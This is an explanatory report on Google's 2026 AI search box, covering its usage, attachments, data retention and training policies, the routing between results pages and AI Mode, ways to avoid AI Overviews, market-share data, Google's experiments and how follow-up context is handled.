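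Datos saw no such jump in the weeks after the redesign. Search Engine Journal reported that in the second quarter AI Mode had 0.13% of US desktop visits, slightly less than in March, and 0.29% in the EU and UK. Since the new box sends people to the ordinary results page, the redesign could meet Google's goals without an immediate rise in visits to AI Mode.

### Do AI features make people search more?

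Around the launch of the new box, Pichai said that people "use search more" when they use Google's AI features, according to VentureBeat. Google had been making the same argument since at least 2025, and in its usage report it called AI features "the leading reason" that searches were at an all-time high.

Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that the total number of searches grew in the third quarter at its fastest annual rate in five years. Pichai attributed this growth to Alphabet's investments in AI. The third quarter was also the first full quarter after the new box began to roll out.

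An earlier Datos report found that desktop Google searches per American user had fallen by nearly 20% in a year, according to MarTech's *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%*. Datos thought the most likely cause was people getting what they needed from AI answers without searching again. The average then recovered from 95.3 searches in December 2025 to 102.5 in March 2026. The earlier fall doesn't contradict Pichai, because total searches can rise while desktop searches per person fall if people move to phones or more people use Google.

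Showing that AI caused the increase is harder, because the people who use AI features most may be those who already searched a lot. Google would need to give the features to some users, withhold them from similar users, and compare how often each group searched. It may well have done this internally, but the public figures don't include such a comparison.

A rising search count shows that people are entering more queries into Google, but they may not be using it for more tasks. Before AI Mode, the person in Zurich might have searched once for lunch and then opened four restaurants' websites. Now they might ask one question and three follow-ups, which would raise the total from one to four if Google counts each as a search. A single detailed question could also replace several keyword searches and lower the total.

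Alphabet's revenue figures are inconclusive. Growth in its Search and other advertising business slowed from 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) to 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 12% in the third, when revenue was $63.35 billion. Searches were growing faster while revenue from them grew more slowly, which is what Google would expect if more searches were going to AI Mode and AI Mode earned less.

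The new box's contribution is even harder to work out. AI Overviews and AI Mode reached France in the same quarter as the record growth in searches, and desktop users had been able to go from AI Overviews to AI Mode for only a few weeks when the quarter began. Any of these changes could have increased searches, including by people who never typed a longer question or accepted a suggestion.

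## Searching with images, files, videos and Chrome tabs

People were asking AI Mode questions with their voices and photos before the new box existed. Adding an attachment to the box generally takes them straight to AI Mode. Google's help pages explain photos and PDFs fairly well but give much less detail about videos.

### Images

On a phone, the plus menu opens the photo gallery or the camera, as 9to5Google reported at the launch. On a computer, users can select an image, drag it into AI Mode or paste it, according to Google's help page for the feature.

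In late November 2026, the Google app began accepting up to ten images in one AI Mode question. Schwartz (2026) reported the change in *Google AI Mode Supports Multiple Image Uploads* and got it to work on an iPhone. Someone choosing paint could photograph ten samples and ask which would suit a north-facing room. Google's help page gives no maximum file size, and no maximum number of images for desktop users.

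A photo contains no search terms, so the system has to produce them. Google explained the process when it added image input to AI Mode in April 2025. Lens, its visual search tool, identifies the objects in the picture, and a Gemini model interprets the scene as a whole. AI Mode then uses query fan-out to search for information about the whole image and individual objects in it. In Google's example, a user photographs a shelf of books and asks for similar ones. AI Mode identifies the books, then looks up those titles and highly rated books like them.

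This method depends heavily on the first step, in which Lens identifies what is in the image. Suppose someone photographs three houseplants and asks which are dangerous to cats. AI Mode could search for each plant by name, along with its effect on cats. If Lens mistakes a lily for something harmless, the searches will find accurate pages about the wrong plant, and the links will seem to support the answer. Grounding can't correct the mistake because Lens makes it before Search retrieves anything.

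### Files

The AI Mode help page lists only one document type, PDF. Other formats may work too, since the page is out of date in places and still recommends Gemini 3 Pro for the hardest questions. The page gives no limit on the size, length or number of files.

Phones got file uploads later than computers. In March 2026, the Google app on Android still accepted only images, according to Android Authority's *This Google AI Mode desktop tool looks nearly ready* (2026). People could upload a PDF from a phone only by opening AI Mode in a browser. Android Authority found an unreleased "Files" option in the app that seemed to work only with PDFs. The new box arrived in May with "Files" in its plus menu.

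By November, the app accepted photos, documents and other files. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google’s testing a faster way to share your files with AI Mode*, also found unfinished code for a shortcut in Android's share sheet, the menu for sending content between apps. The shortcut would let someone reading a PDF in another app send it to AI Mode without looking for the file again.

When Google announced file uploads in 2025, it said AI Mode analyses a file's contents and cross-references them with relevant information from the web. For example, a tenant might upload a lease and ask whether the notice period is legal. AI Mode would need to read the notice period in the lease and look up the law on the web. To find the right law, it would probably have to include the location and type of tenancy from the lease in its searches.

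Google didn't explain in its 2025 post whether the model reads a whole document or only the passages that seem relevant. A system that reads only selected passages could miss an exception on page 40 of a long lease.

### Video and voice

In May, Google listed videos among the new box's inputs, but the AI Mode help page covers only text, voice, images and PDFs. It doesn't give a maximum video length or explain how the system would process a video. Phone users can presumably choose a saved video from the gallery.

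The search box probably takes still frames from a video, transcribes any speech, and runs searches based on both. This would work well for a slow tour of a flat, but it might miss something that happened between two frames. It might also ignore sounds other than speech, which would be a problem for someone filming a washing machine to find out why it rattles.

Google has documented two other ways to ask about video, neither of which requires the user to upload a video file. Search Live, which some American testers got in 2025, works with a live phone camera. In Chrome, AI Mode can appear in a panel beside an open YouTube video and answer questions about it, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode getting deep Chrome integration on desktop, mobile* (2026).

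Voice is simpler. The microphone button lets users speak a question they would otherwise type, and the "Talk" shortcut opens Search Live.

### Chrome tabs

On a computer, Chrome users can open a new tab, choose AI Mode, press the plus button and select "Add recent tabs". They can also use a button in the address bar to ask about the current page, according to Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome*. The instructions don't give a maximum number of tabs, and they say the feature isn't available to everyone yet.

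Google released these tools in the United States in April 2026, a month before the new box. According to Google's *A new way to explore the web with AI Mode in Chrome*, people can add tabs on desktop and mobile, and combine several tabs, images and files in one search. In one of its examples, someone with several hiking sites open adds those tabs and asks for similar trails for children in another area. Cubbins (2026) reported in *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK* that AI Mode reached Chrome's address bar in the United Kingdom in August.

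A shared tab gives Google more than a pasted link would, because Chrome sends the page's contents as well as its address. With only a link, Google would have to use its stored copy of the page or fetch it again, and would probably get the version shown to someone who isn't logged in. A shared tab could include things that appear only after the user logs in, such as a member's discount or a private message. Venkat reports in *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google* that Canary, an early test version of Chrome, shows users a notice that the page's contents are shared.

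In *Chrome AI Mode can now use open tabs for answers and suggestions*, Venkat informally tried a test version by typing "solve question number 3" and got a full answer based on the open page. The prompt would mean nothing without the tab. One trial can show that the system finds the right part of a page, but not how often its answers are correct.

### One question with four attachments

Suppose someone needs a dishwasher for a narrow kitchen. They attach a photo of one they liked at a friend's house, the manufacturer's PDF specification, and two open tabs from shops. They ask, "Which shop is cheaper for this model, including delivery and installation, and will it fit a gap 45 cm wide?"

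Google says in its documentation that AI Mode accepts this mixture and that Lens can identify objects in a photo. But dishwashers from the same range look alike, so the system would probably need the PDF to find the exact model. Google also says that AI Mode analyses a PDF's contents, which here would include the machine's width. The system would then look for the same model number in both tabs, though this is an inference.

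The first shop charges 429 euros for the dishwasher, 35 for delivery and 60 for installation, a total of 524. The second charges 449 with free delivery and 50 for installation, a total of 499. The second shop is 25 euros cheaper, even though its dishwasher costs more.

If one shop shows its installation charge only at checkout, the open tab won't contain it. AI Mode could use fan-out to look for the charge on the web. Google documents fan-out in general, but the exact searches in this example are a guess. An old page might list the first shop's installation charge as 30 euros, which would lower its total to 494 euros and make the wrong shop look cheaper. In its post on combining attachments, Google doesn't explain what AI Mode does when the web and an attachment conflict.

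### What Google keeps

On 27 May 2026, eight days after the new box began to roll out, Android Authority reported that Google was changing how it saves people's search history. A new setting, Search Services History, controls whether Google saves a signed-in user's searches and AI answers. Its Save Media checkbox controls whether Google also saves images, files, audio and video.

Google is still moving accounts to the new settings. Search Services History is on by default for people who had the older Web & App Activity setting on, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Tom's Guide's *Google just changed a major privacy setting* warned that Google may store uploads by default. In June, some Android users saw a pop-up about the change, according to 9to5Google's *New Google Search setting saves images and audio you upload*.

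Google applies different rules to uploads and shared tabs. The table combines information from Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, its help page on saved media and its *Use AI to search & ask about your tabs*.

| Material | How long Google keeps it | May it train AI models? | May people review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and AI answers, with history on | As long as the user chooses; training copies up to 4 years | Yes | Yes |
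| Uploaded images, files, audio and video, with Save Media on | As long as the user chooses; training copies up to 4 years | Yes | Google asks permission before sharing them with outside reviewers to improve its models |
| Contents and screenshots of shared tabs | Screenshots last for the session | No | No |
| Titles and addresses of shared tabs | An unspecified number of months | Unclear | Unclear |

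The last row is unclear because the help pages seem to conflict. The Chrome page rules out training, human review, personalisation and ad targeting for "all raw data" from shared pages. But the history page says Google saves information from sites people browse with AI Mode in Chrome and can use saved history for training. Both could be true if "raw data" means a page's contents but not its title and address. A title can still reveal a lot, for example if it names a clinic.

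Google may treat the same PDF differently depending on how the user shares it. If the user shares it as an open Chrome tab, Google says it keeps its capture only for the session. If the user uploads it as a file with Save Media on, Google adds it to their saved history and may use it for training.

Google disconnects saved material from the user's account before using it for training. Deleting the original afterwards doesn't remove the training copy, which Google can keep for up to four years. Switching off Save Media keeps new uploads out of training unless the user sends feedback, but it doesn't delete earlier uploads, which Google can continue to use until the user deletes them.

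Turning off Save Media leaves the rest of the history on. If someone uploads a letter from a hospital, Google won't save the letter, but it can still save an AI answer that repeats the diagnosis. To stop Google from saving the answer too, the user has to turn off Search Services History, though Google will still use the letter to answer the question.

Google runs a separate programme in which people donate their image searches for human review. It is off by default, and each device has its own setting. It covers images from Lens and Circle to Search, an Android feature for searching whatever is on the screen. Google keeps reviewed images for up to four years, even if the user deletes the originals, according to its help page on donations.

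Users have also been able to use temporary threads since 17 November. Keverenge (2026), in *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved*, reports that these conversations stay out of the user's history, ignore past preferences and don't affect later personalisation. Google was releasing them worldwide in desktop and mobile browsers. Temporary threads should also keep attachments out of training, but this is an inference from Google's training policy, which covers saved history.

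### Work accounts, schools and children

Companies can stop Google from training on data from many of Chrome's own AI features. Those protections don't cover AI Mode, which has its own terms, according to Google's guide for organisations. An employee who uploads a contract to AI Mode therefore can't assume that the company's usual Chrome protections apply. Administrators can restrict AI Mode in Chrome through company policies.

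Those policies may not cover Google's website. *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget* (YakovVoloch, 2026), a January post on an Android business forum, said that two Chrome policies had failed to remove AI Mode from the search bar on google.com. A reply suggested that the policies were working as intended. The exchange predates the redesign, but the new box is on the same website.

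Google says it doesn't use Search Services History from school accounts, including uploaded media, to train generative AI models. It can still save students' uploads to their accounts. Administrators can prevent this for Search by turning off the "Search and Assistant" service, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. The new settings began reaching schools in November, but Google doesn't expect them to reach schools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria until 2027.

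Parents can manage the settings for supervised children's accounts through Google's Family Link app. AI Mode's personalised answers are only for adults, while its experimental version in Search Labs is open to people aged 13 and over. Google limited PDF uploads to adults when it introduced them in 2025. The current AI Mode help page gives no separate minimum age for attachments.

### Private documents in an ordinary search box

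The main privacy concern is that people can now upload bank statements and medical letters to the search box. Someone who searches for "tax on a foreign pension" reveals an interest in the subject. If they upload their pension statement, they also reveal their name, account number and balance. Documents often contain information about other people, such as a landlord or a colleague, who never agreed to share it.

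Google's safeguards are stronger for tabs than for uploads. Google protects uploads partly by disconnecting the data from the user's account, but that doesn't remove a name printed at the top of a letter. Google says it also uses filters to remove identifying and sensitive information, but its history page has no figures on how much those filters miss.

Tabs carry a different risk, because people may forget what is on a page or which pages are open. So far, users have had to choose which tabs to share. Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs* describes a setting, tested in Chrome Canary, that would automatically share relevant tabs in every conversation. The setting was off by default and came with a list of sites that Chrome should never share. A block could take up to 30 minutes to take effect if a conversation was already using the site.

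Bonk (2026), in *Google now uses your uploaded search media to train AI*, told readers they could opt out by changing a few settings, which is easy enough for people who know about them. Google can keep a training copy after the user deletes the original, so anyone asking about a bank statement would be safer switching off Save Media before uploading it.

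## Which kind of answer the user gets

Someone who attaches a bank statement in the new box goes to AI Mode, while someone who only types a question goes to the results page. Neither has to pick a mode first, which is what Google wanted. Some coverage of the launch implied that the box also assesses each question and sends it to whichever of the two suits it better. TechRadar, for example, described a box that can "decide on the fly" what kind of AI might help, and concluded that AI Mode was now inside the ordinary search box.

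Reid gave a simpler account, saying that searches from the box go to the main results page because the box is "an upgrade of our traditional search box", as VentureBeat quoted her. People can type any question, short or long, without first choosing between the results page and AI Mode. Where the question goes depends on how they submit it. If they type it and press Enter, they get a results page. If they add an attachment, ask a follow-up from an AI Overview or press the AI Mode button, they go to AI Mode. Google also decides automatically whether to put an AI Overview at the top of the results page.

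### From a two-word search to a PDF

Searches for "passport renewal" and "Can I renew my passport from abroad if it has already expired?" both go to the results page, but the full question is more likely to bring up an AI Overview. The Verge, a technology news site, reported at the launch that questions in natural language "reliably" bring one up, and that a question with an attachment goes straight to AI Mode. 9to5Google (2024) had already written that AI Overviews would appear on many searches, "especially if you ask a question".

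Mehta (2026) wrote in *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button* that people who press Enter or click a suggestion still get regular results unless they deliberately click AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* that the homepage’s AI Mode button has toggled between AI Mode and ordinary Search since late November.

The table follows the passport example through the main cases, as they stood in early December 2026.

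| What the user does | What they get | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Types "passport renewal" and presses Enter | Results page, perhaps with an AI Overview | VentureBeat; Google |
| Types the full question and presses Enter | Results page, usually with an AI Overview | VentureBeat; The Verge |
| Clicks a suggested question | Results page | Mehta |
| Asks "How long does that take?" from the AI Overview | AI Mode | Google |
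| Attaches a PDF of a letter from the passport office | AI Mode | The Verge |
| Presses the AI Mode button on the homepage | AI Mode, until they press it again | Schwartz |
| Searches, then selects the Web tab | Text links without an AI Overview | Google |

A results page has both a search bar at the top and a follow-up field in the AI Overview. If the user types "How long does that take?" into the search bar and presses Enter, they start another ordinary search, and the results may have nothing to do with passports.

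Photos are also less predictable than the PDF. Google says people may get an AI Overview when they search with an image or use Circle to Search, so a photo can lead to a results page. The same photo added with the plus button on the homepage goes to AI Mode.

AI Mode sometimes falls back on web links, and a user can get an AI summary without choosing a mode.

### When an AI Overview appears

Google has published only its general rule that AI Overviews appear when they would be especially helpful. Its help page gives the example of a person who wants "to quickly understand information from a range of sources". The full passport question fits that example because the answer may depend on the person's country, how long ago the passport expired and whether they need to travel soon. Someone who types "passport renewal" may only want the government's application page.

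Users can predict little from this rule because Google doesn't explain how it measures helpfulness, how confident its systems must be, or whether a search's length alone makes an AI Overview more likely. The Verge's "reliably" is a reporter's observation, with no percentage given. Drecksler's news summary put the share of all searches with an AI Overview at 43% in 2026, but any such share depends on which searches the tracker samples, because questions trigger AI Overviews more often than shop names do.

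If full questions bring up AI Overviews more often, the fuller questions that the box suggests probably do too. Someone who wants the official form can type "passport renewal form" instead of a full question for a better chance of a page that starts with links, though Google doesn't promise this.

### Do people want to choose?

Reid defended the design by telling reporters that some "power users" had sought out AI Mode, but most users didn't want to think about whether they wanted "more of a traditional page or an AI-forward search experience". TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years* (2026) reported that she also wanted to remove the "friction" between AI Overviews and AI Mode. In an NPR interview carried by WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, she said Google had learned from AI Overviews that people want "a mix of both" AI and the web.

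This is practical because the person with the expired passport doesn't know before searching whether the best answer is a government page or a summary of several pages. If they had to choose between two modes, they would be guessing, and if they guessed wrong they would have to search again. A results page with both an AI Overview and links lets them compare the two, though this takes some scrolling.

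Reid's evidence about what people want is weaker. VentureBeat reported Google's figure of more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, compared with a billion for AI Mode. Those numbers fit her view that most people stay on the ordinary page, but AI Overviews appear without anyone asking for them, so the larger figure isn't evidence that people prefer them. Google could learn more by offering some users a lasting choice and counting how many used it.

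Critics told NPR that putting more AI into Search could take agency away from users and make it harder to tell where information comes from. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, accused Google of force-feeding users AI with no way to opt out (Tom's Guide, *Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right that Google offers no permanent way to opt out of AI Overviews.

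Reid's argument that most people don't want to choose is a good reason to have a sensible default, but not a reason to leave out a setting for people who do. An on/off switch for AI Overviews would add no friction for anyone who never opened the settings.

When Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, two years before the new box, it explained on a help page why users couldn't turn them off. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*, Google said it had tested the feature extensively in Search Labs to learn where generative AI helps most. It also compared AI Overviews to knowledge panels, the boxes of facts about people and places, which users can't turn off either. The comparison is weak, because a model writes each AI Overview and Google warns on the same page that they "can and will make mistakes". Testing can show where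 AI Overviews help on average, but some people will still have good reasons not to want one.

Before the May launch, TechRadar asked Google whether people could opt out of the AI. A representative replied that using the new box "does not mean that you will only get AI responses" and that people would continue to get a range of results. That is accurate, but the representative did not say whether people could opt out. Results still include links, though TechRadar expected them to appear below an AI Overview and worried that people would stop scrolling down to them.

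### Ways around the AI

The simplest way to avoid an AI Overview is the Web tab, which Google introduced in May 2024 along with the general release of AI Overviews. After searching, the user selects "Web" from the filters on the results page and gets only text links. This also removes older features such as the map, which someone looking for a passport photo shop might want.

People who want the web-only view every time can add "udm=14" to the address of a search, which makes Google open that view directly. Built In's *How to Hide Google AI Overviews From Your Search Results* explains that this also skips shopping blocks and the "People Also Ask" panels. Unlike the Web tab, this method can be set as the browser's default, so searches from the address bar open the web-only view automatically.

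Built In also describes a way to hide the AI Overview but keep the rest of the page. The user installs an ad-blocking browser extension and adds a custom rule to it. The rule identifies the AI Overview by an arbitrary name in the page's code, so it would stop working if Google changed that name.

None of these methods removes the new box. The user still types into a field that expands and offers AI suggestions, even though the results page then has no AI. Having no way to opt out of the box probably matters less than having no setting to turn off AI Overviews, since people can ignore a suggestion more easily than a summary that fills the top of the screen.

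### Did people leave Google?

DuckDuckGo published figures within a week of the announcement. US installs of its app were 18.1% higher on average from 20 to 25 May than from 13 to 18 May, with a peak increase of 30.5% on 25 May (ThePrint, 2026). iPhone installs rose by 33% on average. Visits to the version of DuckDuckGo's search page with AI features turned off rose by about 22.7%.

The timing supports DuckDuckGo's explanation that people were reacting to Google. The two periods cover the same days of the week. Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs after Google put more AI* (2026) adds that growth in the United States was several times the international rate and lasted through the Memorial Day weekend, when activity usually falls. News coverage may also have contributed, since stories about the new box gave DuckDuckGo a lot of publicity.

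But six days of installs can't show that people switched. DuckDuckGo gave percentages without the number of installs, and someone who installs an app may go back to Google the next day. DuckDuckGo is also small. According to Search Engine Journal, the web analytics company StatCounter put its share of worldwide search at 0.76% in March 2026, against 90.01% for Google. Even if total use of DuckDuckGo had risen by 18%, a much bigger change than an 18% rise in new installs, its share would have risen by only about 0.14 percentage points.

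Longer-term data shows no large drop in Google's market share. *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which also uses StatCounter, gives Google an average share of 90.42% for January to September 2026, up from 89.92% in 2025. That average includes months before the redesign, but Google had less than 90% in February and 90.01% in March, so it must have averaged more than 90.5% in the other seven months. Four of those seven came entirely after the launch, so a large fall over the summer is very unlikely.

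Worldwide figures could still hide a small move in the United States, where DuckDuckGo saw most of its growth. StatCounter's search shares also leave out much chatbot use, including use of ChatGPT. People who moved to a chatbot after May would be missing from the data, though they presumably weren't trying to avoid AI.

Market share is a poor measure of whether people like the box, because someone can dislike it and keep using Google out of habit. The reactions journalists collected were mostly negative, but they came from people who cared enough to post about the change, so they can't show how common the dislike was among other users.

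### What Google tested between June and November

Google runs many experiments on small groups of users, and observers often report them before the company comments. Several experiments after May tested conflicting changes to AI Mode's place in Search.

In June, Windows Report found a hidden option in Chrome Canary that sent searches to AI Mode by default. Engadget's *Google experiments with sending Chrome searches straight to AI* (2026) reported that the option worked when switched on and looked more finished than most prototypes. Rajan Patel, a Google Search engineering executive, responded on 5 June that "this was an error" and that Google wasn't planning to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches. A note in the code described the option as "just for exploration". Both explanations could be true if Google was exploring the idea and published the option by mistake.

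Some people had reason to suspect that Google would make AI Mode the default for Search. TechSpot (2026) recalled that when a user suggested this in September 2025, Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied "soon :)". After angry reactions, Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, said he "wouldn't read too much into this". Google had not made AI Mode the default by early December 2026.

In August, the test moved to the homepage. TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button* described a version for signed-out users that replaced the "Google Search" button with three others, labelled "Create images", "Ask about files" and "Brainstorm". "Brainstorm" opened AI Mode. This version kept the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which skips the results and opens a page directly. The original homepage came back when users signed in. TechSpot found few people on Reddit who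 were looking forward to the change.

A test in September added an AI Mode button to the search bar on the results page. Dwayne Cubbins, a technology writer, asked whether Google was trying to "force people to use AI Mode" and complained that he now had to press Enter for a regular search because the search button had gone. In *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page*, Schwartz (2026) reports that he also got the new button but could still search normally, and he suspected that Google was testing several versions. The button didn't appear for every search.

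Google then seemed to try showing AI Mode less. In early November, a user named Len Raleigh found the AI Mode button missing from the homepage in a private Chrome window, although he still had it on other machines. In *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar*, Schwartz (2026) said he couldn't reproduce this, but thought Google was probably hiding the button from a tiny group to compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Ten days later, the search consultant Glenn Gabe saw a results page with no AI Mode tab and no follow-up field in the AI Overview, which Schwartz couldn't reproduce either.

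These sightings attracted attention because of their timing. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, pointed out that Raleigh's post came two days after Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said AI Mode earned less than traditional search. Some observers wondered whether Google was measuring how much money it would make without AI Mode. That is possible, but removing a feature in a test is also the normal way to find out what it does. Rijo noted that Google was still expanding the adverts in AI Mode, which it would have little reason to do if it planned to drop the feature.

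### What Google launched in late November

Google settled much of the speculation within a week of Gabe's post. On 19 November, Stein announced a new desktop homepage for users worldwide, with a collapsible sidebar listing their recent AI searches. He wrote that people were asking more questions that "aren't just one and done", and that the sidebar had "made a big difference" in testing, but he gave no figures.

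Stein's announcement didn't mention that Google was removing the "Google Search" button. Mehta reported that Google was phasing it out and adding buttons for creating images, uploading files and brainstorming with Gemini, much as in the August test. Those options had previously been in the plus menu. Google again kept the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button. Dent (2026) reported in *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* that Google went ahead "despite complaints from users and employees alike".

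Removing the "Google Search" button changed less than the headlines implied, because pressing Enter still produced the ordinary results page and many people had probably never used the button. The removal matters more to people who prefer to click and to anyone who relied on the button's label to know what would happen next. The three buttons that replaced it all offer AI features.

Google changed the AI Mode button about a week later. The button had previously opened a separate "chatbot-like search experience", according to The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Is Putting AI Chats Right On the Homepage* (2026). It now switches the homepage itself between the two interfaces. Sachin Patel of the news site Search Engine Watch wrote that pressing it opens the sidebar and shows suggested prompts in a new layout. Schwartz compared it to Pivot, a similar switch that Yahoo had announced earlier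 that month.

### Has the choice of mode gone?

Users can still choose between Search and AI Mode, and the choice is now easier to see on the desktop homepage than it was in May. Reid wanted most people not to have to think about where to go. Six months later, Google added a homepage switch for choosing between the two. The switch is compatible with Reid's goal as long as people can ignore it, and someone who opens Google, types "passport renewal" and presses Enter still gets the results page.

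However, the switch could cause a new kind of mistake. If the homepage is showing AI Mode, pressing Enter presumably sends the question there, so the same question would get a different kind of answer depending on whether the person had used the switch, perhaps a minute earlier. Google could reduce the risk by making the two layouts look very different, which the sidebar and suggested prompts may help with.

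Users have much less control over the results page. They can't tell Google in advance whether they want an AI Overview, and using the Web tab to avoid one means giving up other features. The September test would have added another AI Mode button to the results page, and the November tests would have removed the tab and the follow-up field, but none of them offered a results page with everything except the AI.

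## Continuing from an AI Overview into AI Mode

On 19 May 2026, Google extended the option to ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and get the answer in AI Mode. The homepage switch suits people who know from the start that they want a conversation, while this option serves those who think of another question only after reading the Overview.

### The path, screen by screen

Someone who searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" sees a shortened Overview at the top of the results page, with a "Show more" button below it. On a computer, clicking the button reveals the rest of the Overview and a text field labelled "Ask anything". Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that before late August this field appeared only after the click. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a follow-up box directly below the Overview in the May version, which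 is consistent with Kerns's account if it meant the expanded Overview.

When the user types a question into the field, AI Mode opens and answers it.

On phones in January, however, according to Li, tapping "Show more" to finish reading an Overview took people to AI Mode's chat interface, so they could end up there without asking anything.

In its January and May announcements, Google describes how to go from an AI Overview into AI Mode but not how to go back. The browser's back button presumably returns the user to the results page, with the original links still below the Overview. Any links that AI Mode found for later questions would stay in the conversation.

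The January version was only for phones, and PPC Land (2026) noted at the time that Google hadn't specified whether desktop would follow. In January, Google wrote of "keeping the context from AI Overviews". In May, it added that links and supporting articles "get even more relevant" as people explore, but it described no new mechanism, so both versions may handle context in the same way.

### Why a follow-up needs context

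Context means the earlier questions, answers and attachments that the system uses to interpret the next question. For example, an Overview might recommend applying a lawn herbicide, pulling weeds by hand and sowing extra grass seed. The user then asks, "which of these is safe for dogs?" and then, "and in winter?" As ordinary searches without this context, these questions could bring up unrelated pages about dog food and winter coats.

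The table shows what the system has to work out. The full questions and searches are illustrations, not records of what AI Mode did.

| What the user types | The full question | Searches the system might run |
|---|---|---|
| "which of these is safe for dogs?" | Which of these ways to deal with lawn weeds is safe for dogs: using a lawn herbicide, pulling weeds by hand or sowing extra grass seed? | "lawn herbicide safe for dogs"; "how long to keep dogs off grass after weedkiller"; "is grass seed harmful to dogs" |
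| "and in winter?" | Which of the dog-safe ways to deal with lawn weeds can I use in winter? | "pulling lawn weeds in winter"; "sowing grass seed in winter"; "pet-safe winter weed control" |

The second follow-up is only three words long, but the system needs the context of the lawn, the weeds, the dog and the list of methods to interpret it. The user might instead want to know whether a lawn treated with weedkiller is safe for the dog in winter.

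One solution is to have a model rewrite each follow-up as a full question before the system searches. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for conversations that rely on retrieved documents, includes an instruction for this. The model must reword the user's last message so that it makes sense on its own, stay close to the original wording, and leave the message unchanged if it is already clear.

Rewriting the question helps a good deal. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues tested this at IBM on 214 questions that depended on earlier turns. Their best search system found 39% of the relevant passages in its top five results when given only the user's last message, and 52% when given a rewritten question. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a gain of 22 percentage points on 260 such questions from the original benchmark.

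Both tests used fixed collections of documents rather than Google Search. They make it plausible that links become more relevant when a system uses context, but even with rewriting, the IBM system missed almost half of the relevant passages.

Google has used this method in its voice assistant, which rewrote follow-ups to include the missing context (Google, 2022). Google generated several versions of each follow-up, then scored and ranked them to choose the wording. Google doesn't mention rewriting in the May announcement.

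### What Google leaves out

Google promises in the announcement that context carries over, but doesn't explain how much of the conversation it keeps or for how long. It also doesn't say whether AI Mode receives the Overview's text and sources or only the original question.

This matters for a question like "which of these is safe for dogs?" If AI Mode received only the original search, it would have to generate its own list of methods, and might answer about ones that weren't in the Overview. With the Overview's text, it could identify the three methods the user meant. With the sources as well, it could check the herbicide page for a warning about pets without finding the page again.

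AI Mode probably receives at least the text of the AI Overview. Google wrote in January about keeping context "from AI Overviews", and phone users could finish reading an Overview inside AI Mode.

Google's patent applications show how it might carry context, but companies sometimes apply for patents on methods they never use. In the application "Search with stateful chat", as quoted by PPC Land, the context can include earlier searches from the same session, and each answer can become part of the context for the next turn. A model uses the context to generate "synthetic queries", a process that resembles query fan-out. The search consultant Michael King believes this application describes AI Mode, but Google made the first filing in February 2023, two years before AI Mode launched.

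Prosecution Insights' *Search with Stateful Chat* (2026) shows that the application's claims cover the conversation as well as information from earlier results pages and the documents listed on them, and the user's emails, schedule and location. In April 2026, the US patent examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious. The rejection concerns whether Google can patent the method, but doesn't show whether Google uses it.

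Agent Search, a separate Google Cloud product, is a simpler example. According to its documentation, it stores a conversation as pairs of questions and answers and marks the conversation as in progress or completed. A system like this could supply the Overview's list when the user asks about "these", but the documentation isn't evidence of how AI Mode works.

### When context causes mistakes

A system that keeps context also has to drop it when it no longer applies. If the person with the lawn types "what about moss?", they probably still mean the lawn and still have the dog. If they then ask for the best time to paint a fence, the lawn no longer matters, though the dog might. *Combining Parameters of Multiple Search Queries That Share a Line of Inquiry* (Carbune and Sharifi, 2021), a Google patent application, describes combining a new search with earlier ones. As the title implies, the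 system would have to detect when the user had changed the subject.

Rewriting a question that already makes sense on its own may do less harm than expected. In the IBM experiment, rewriting also helped with these questions, raising the average share of relevant passages found from 40% to 46%, though some searches may still have got worse.

Ambiguous words are another problem. After an answer about both weedkiller and grass seed, "how long does it take to work?" could refer to either. The system could ask which one the user means or answer for both. Rosenthal and colleagues gave 13 models, none of them from Google, questions too vague to have one clear meaning and told them to point out when they needed more information. The models tended to choose a plausible meaning and answer anyway.

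Google may be working on a way to clear up an ambiguous "it". Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*, reported on 30 November that Google was testing multiple-choice questions for users in AI Mode. These could clarify what a user means, but they could also just keep the conversation going.

A mistake in the Overview may be the hardest problem to notice. Suppose the Overview's list of lawn weedkillers wrongly includes a patio product that also kills grass. When the user asks about dogs, AI Mode might find accurate pages saying the product is safe for pets once dry, and recommend it. The later searches could all return correct information without showing that the product will ruin the lawn.

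Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how often mistakes persist. They gave models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding, and had another model write two follow-ups to each. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. The rate of unsupported claims also rose over the three turns for legal, medical and research questions. It fell for coding questions, apparently because the follow-ups were narrower than the opening question.

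The lawn follow-ups also get narrower, so the coding result may be relevant. Fan and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro without web search because their checking system couldn't open the links that Google's tool returned. AI Mode can search again at each turn, so it could find its mistake, but only if it searches for the right thing.
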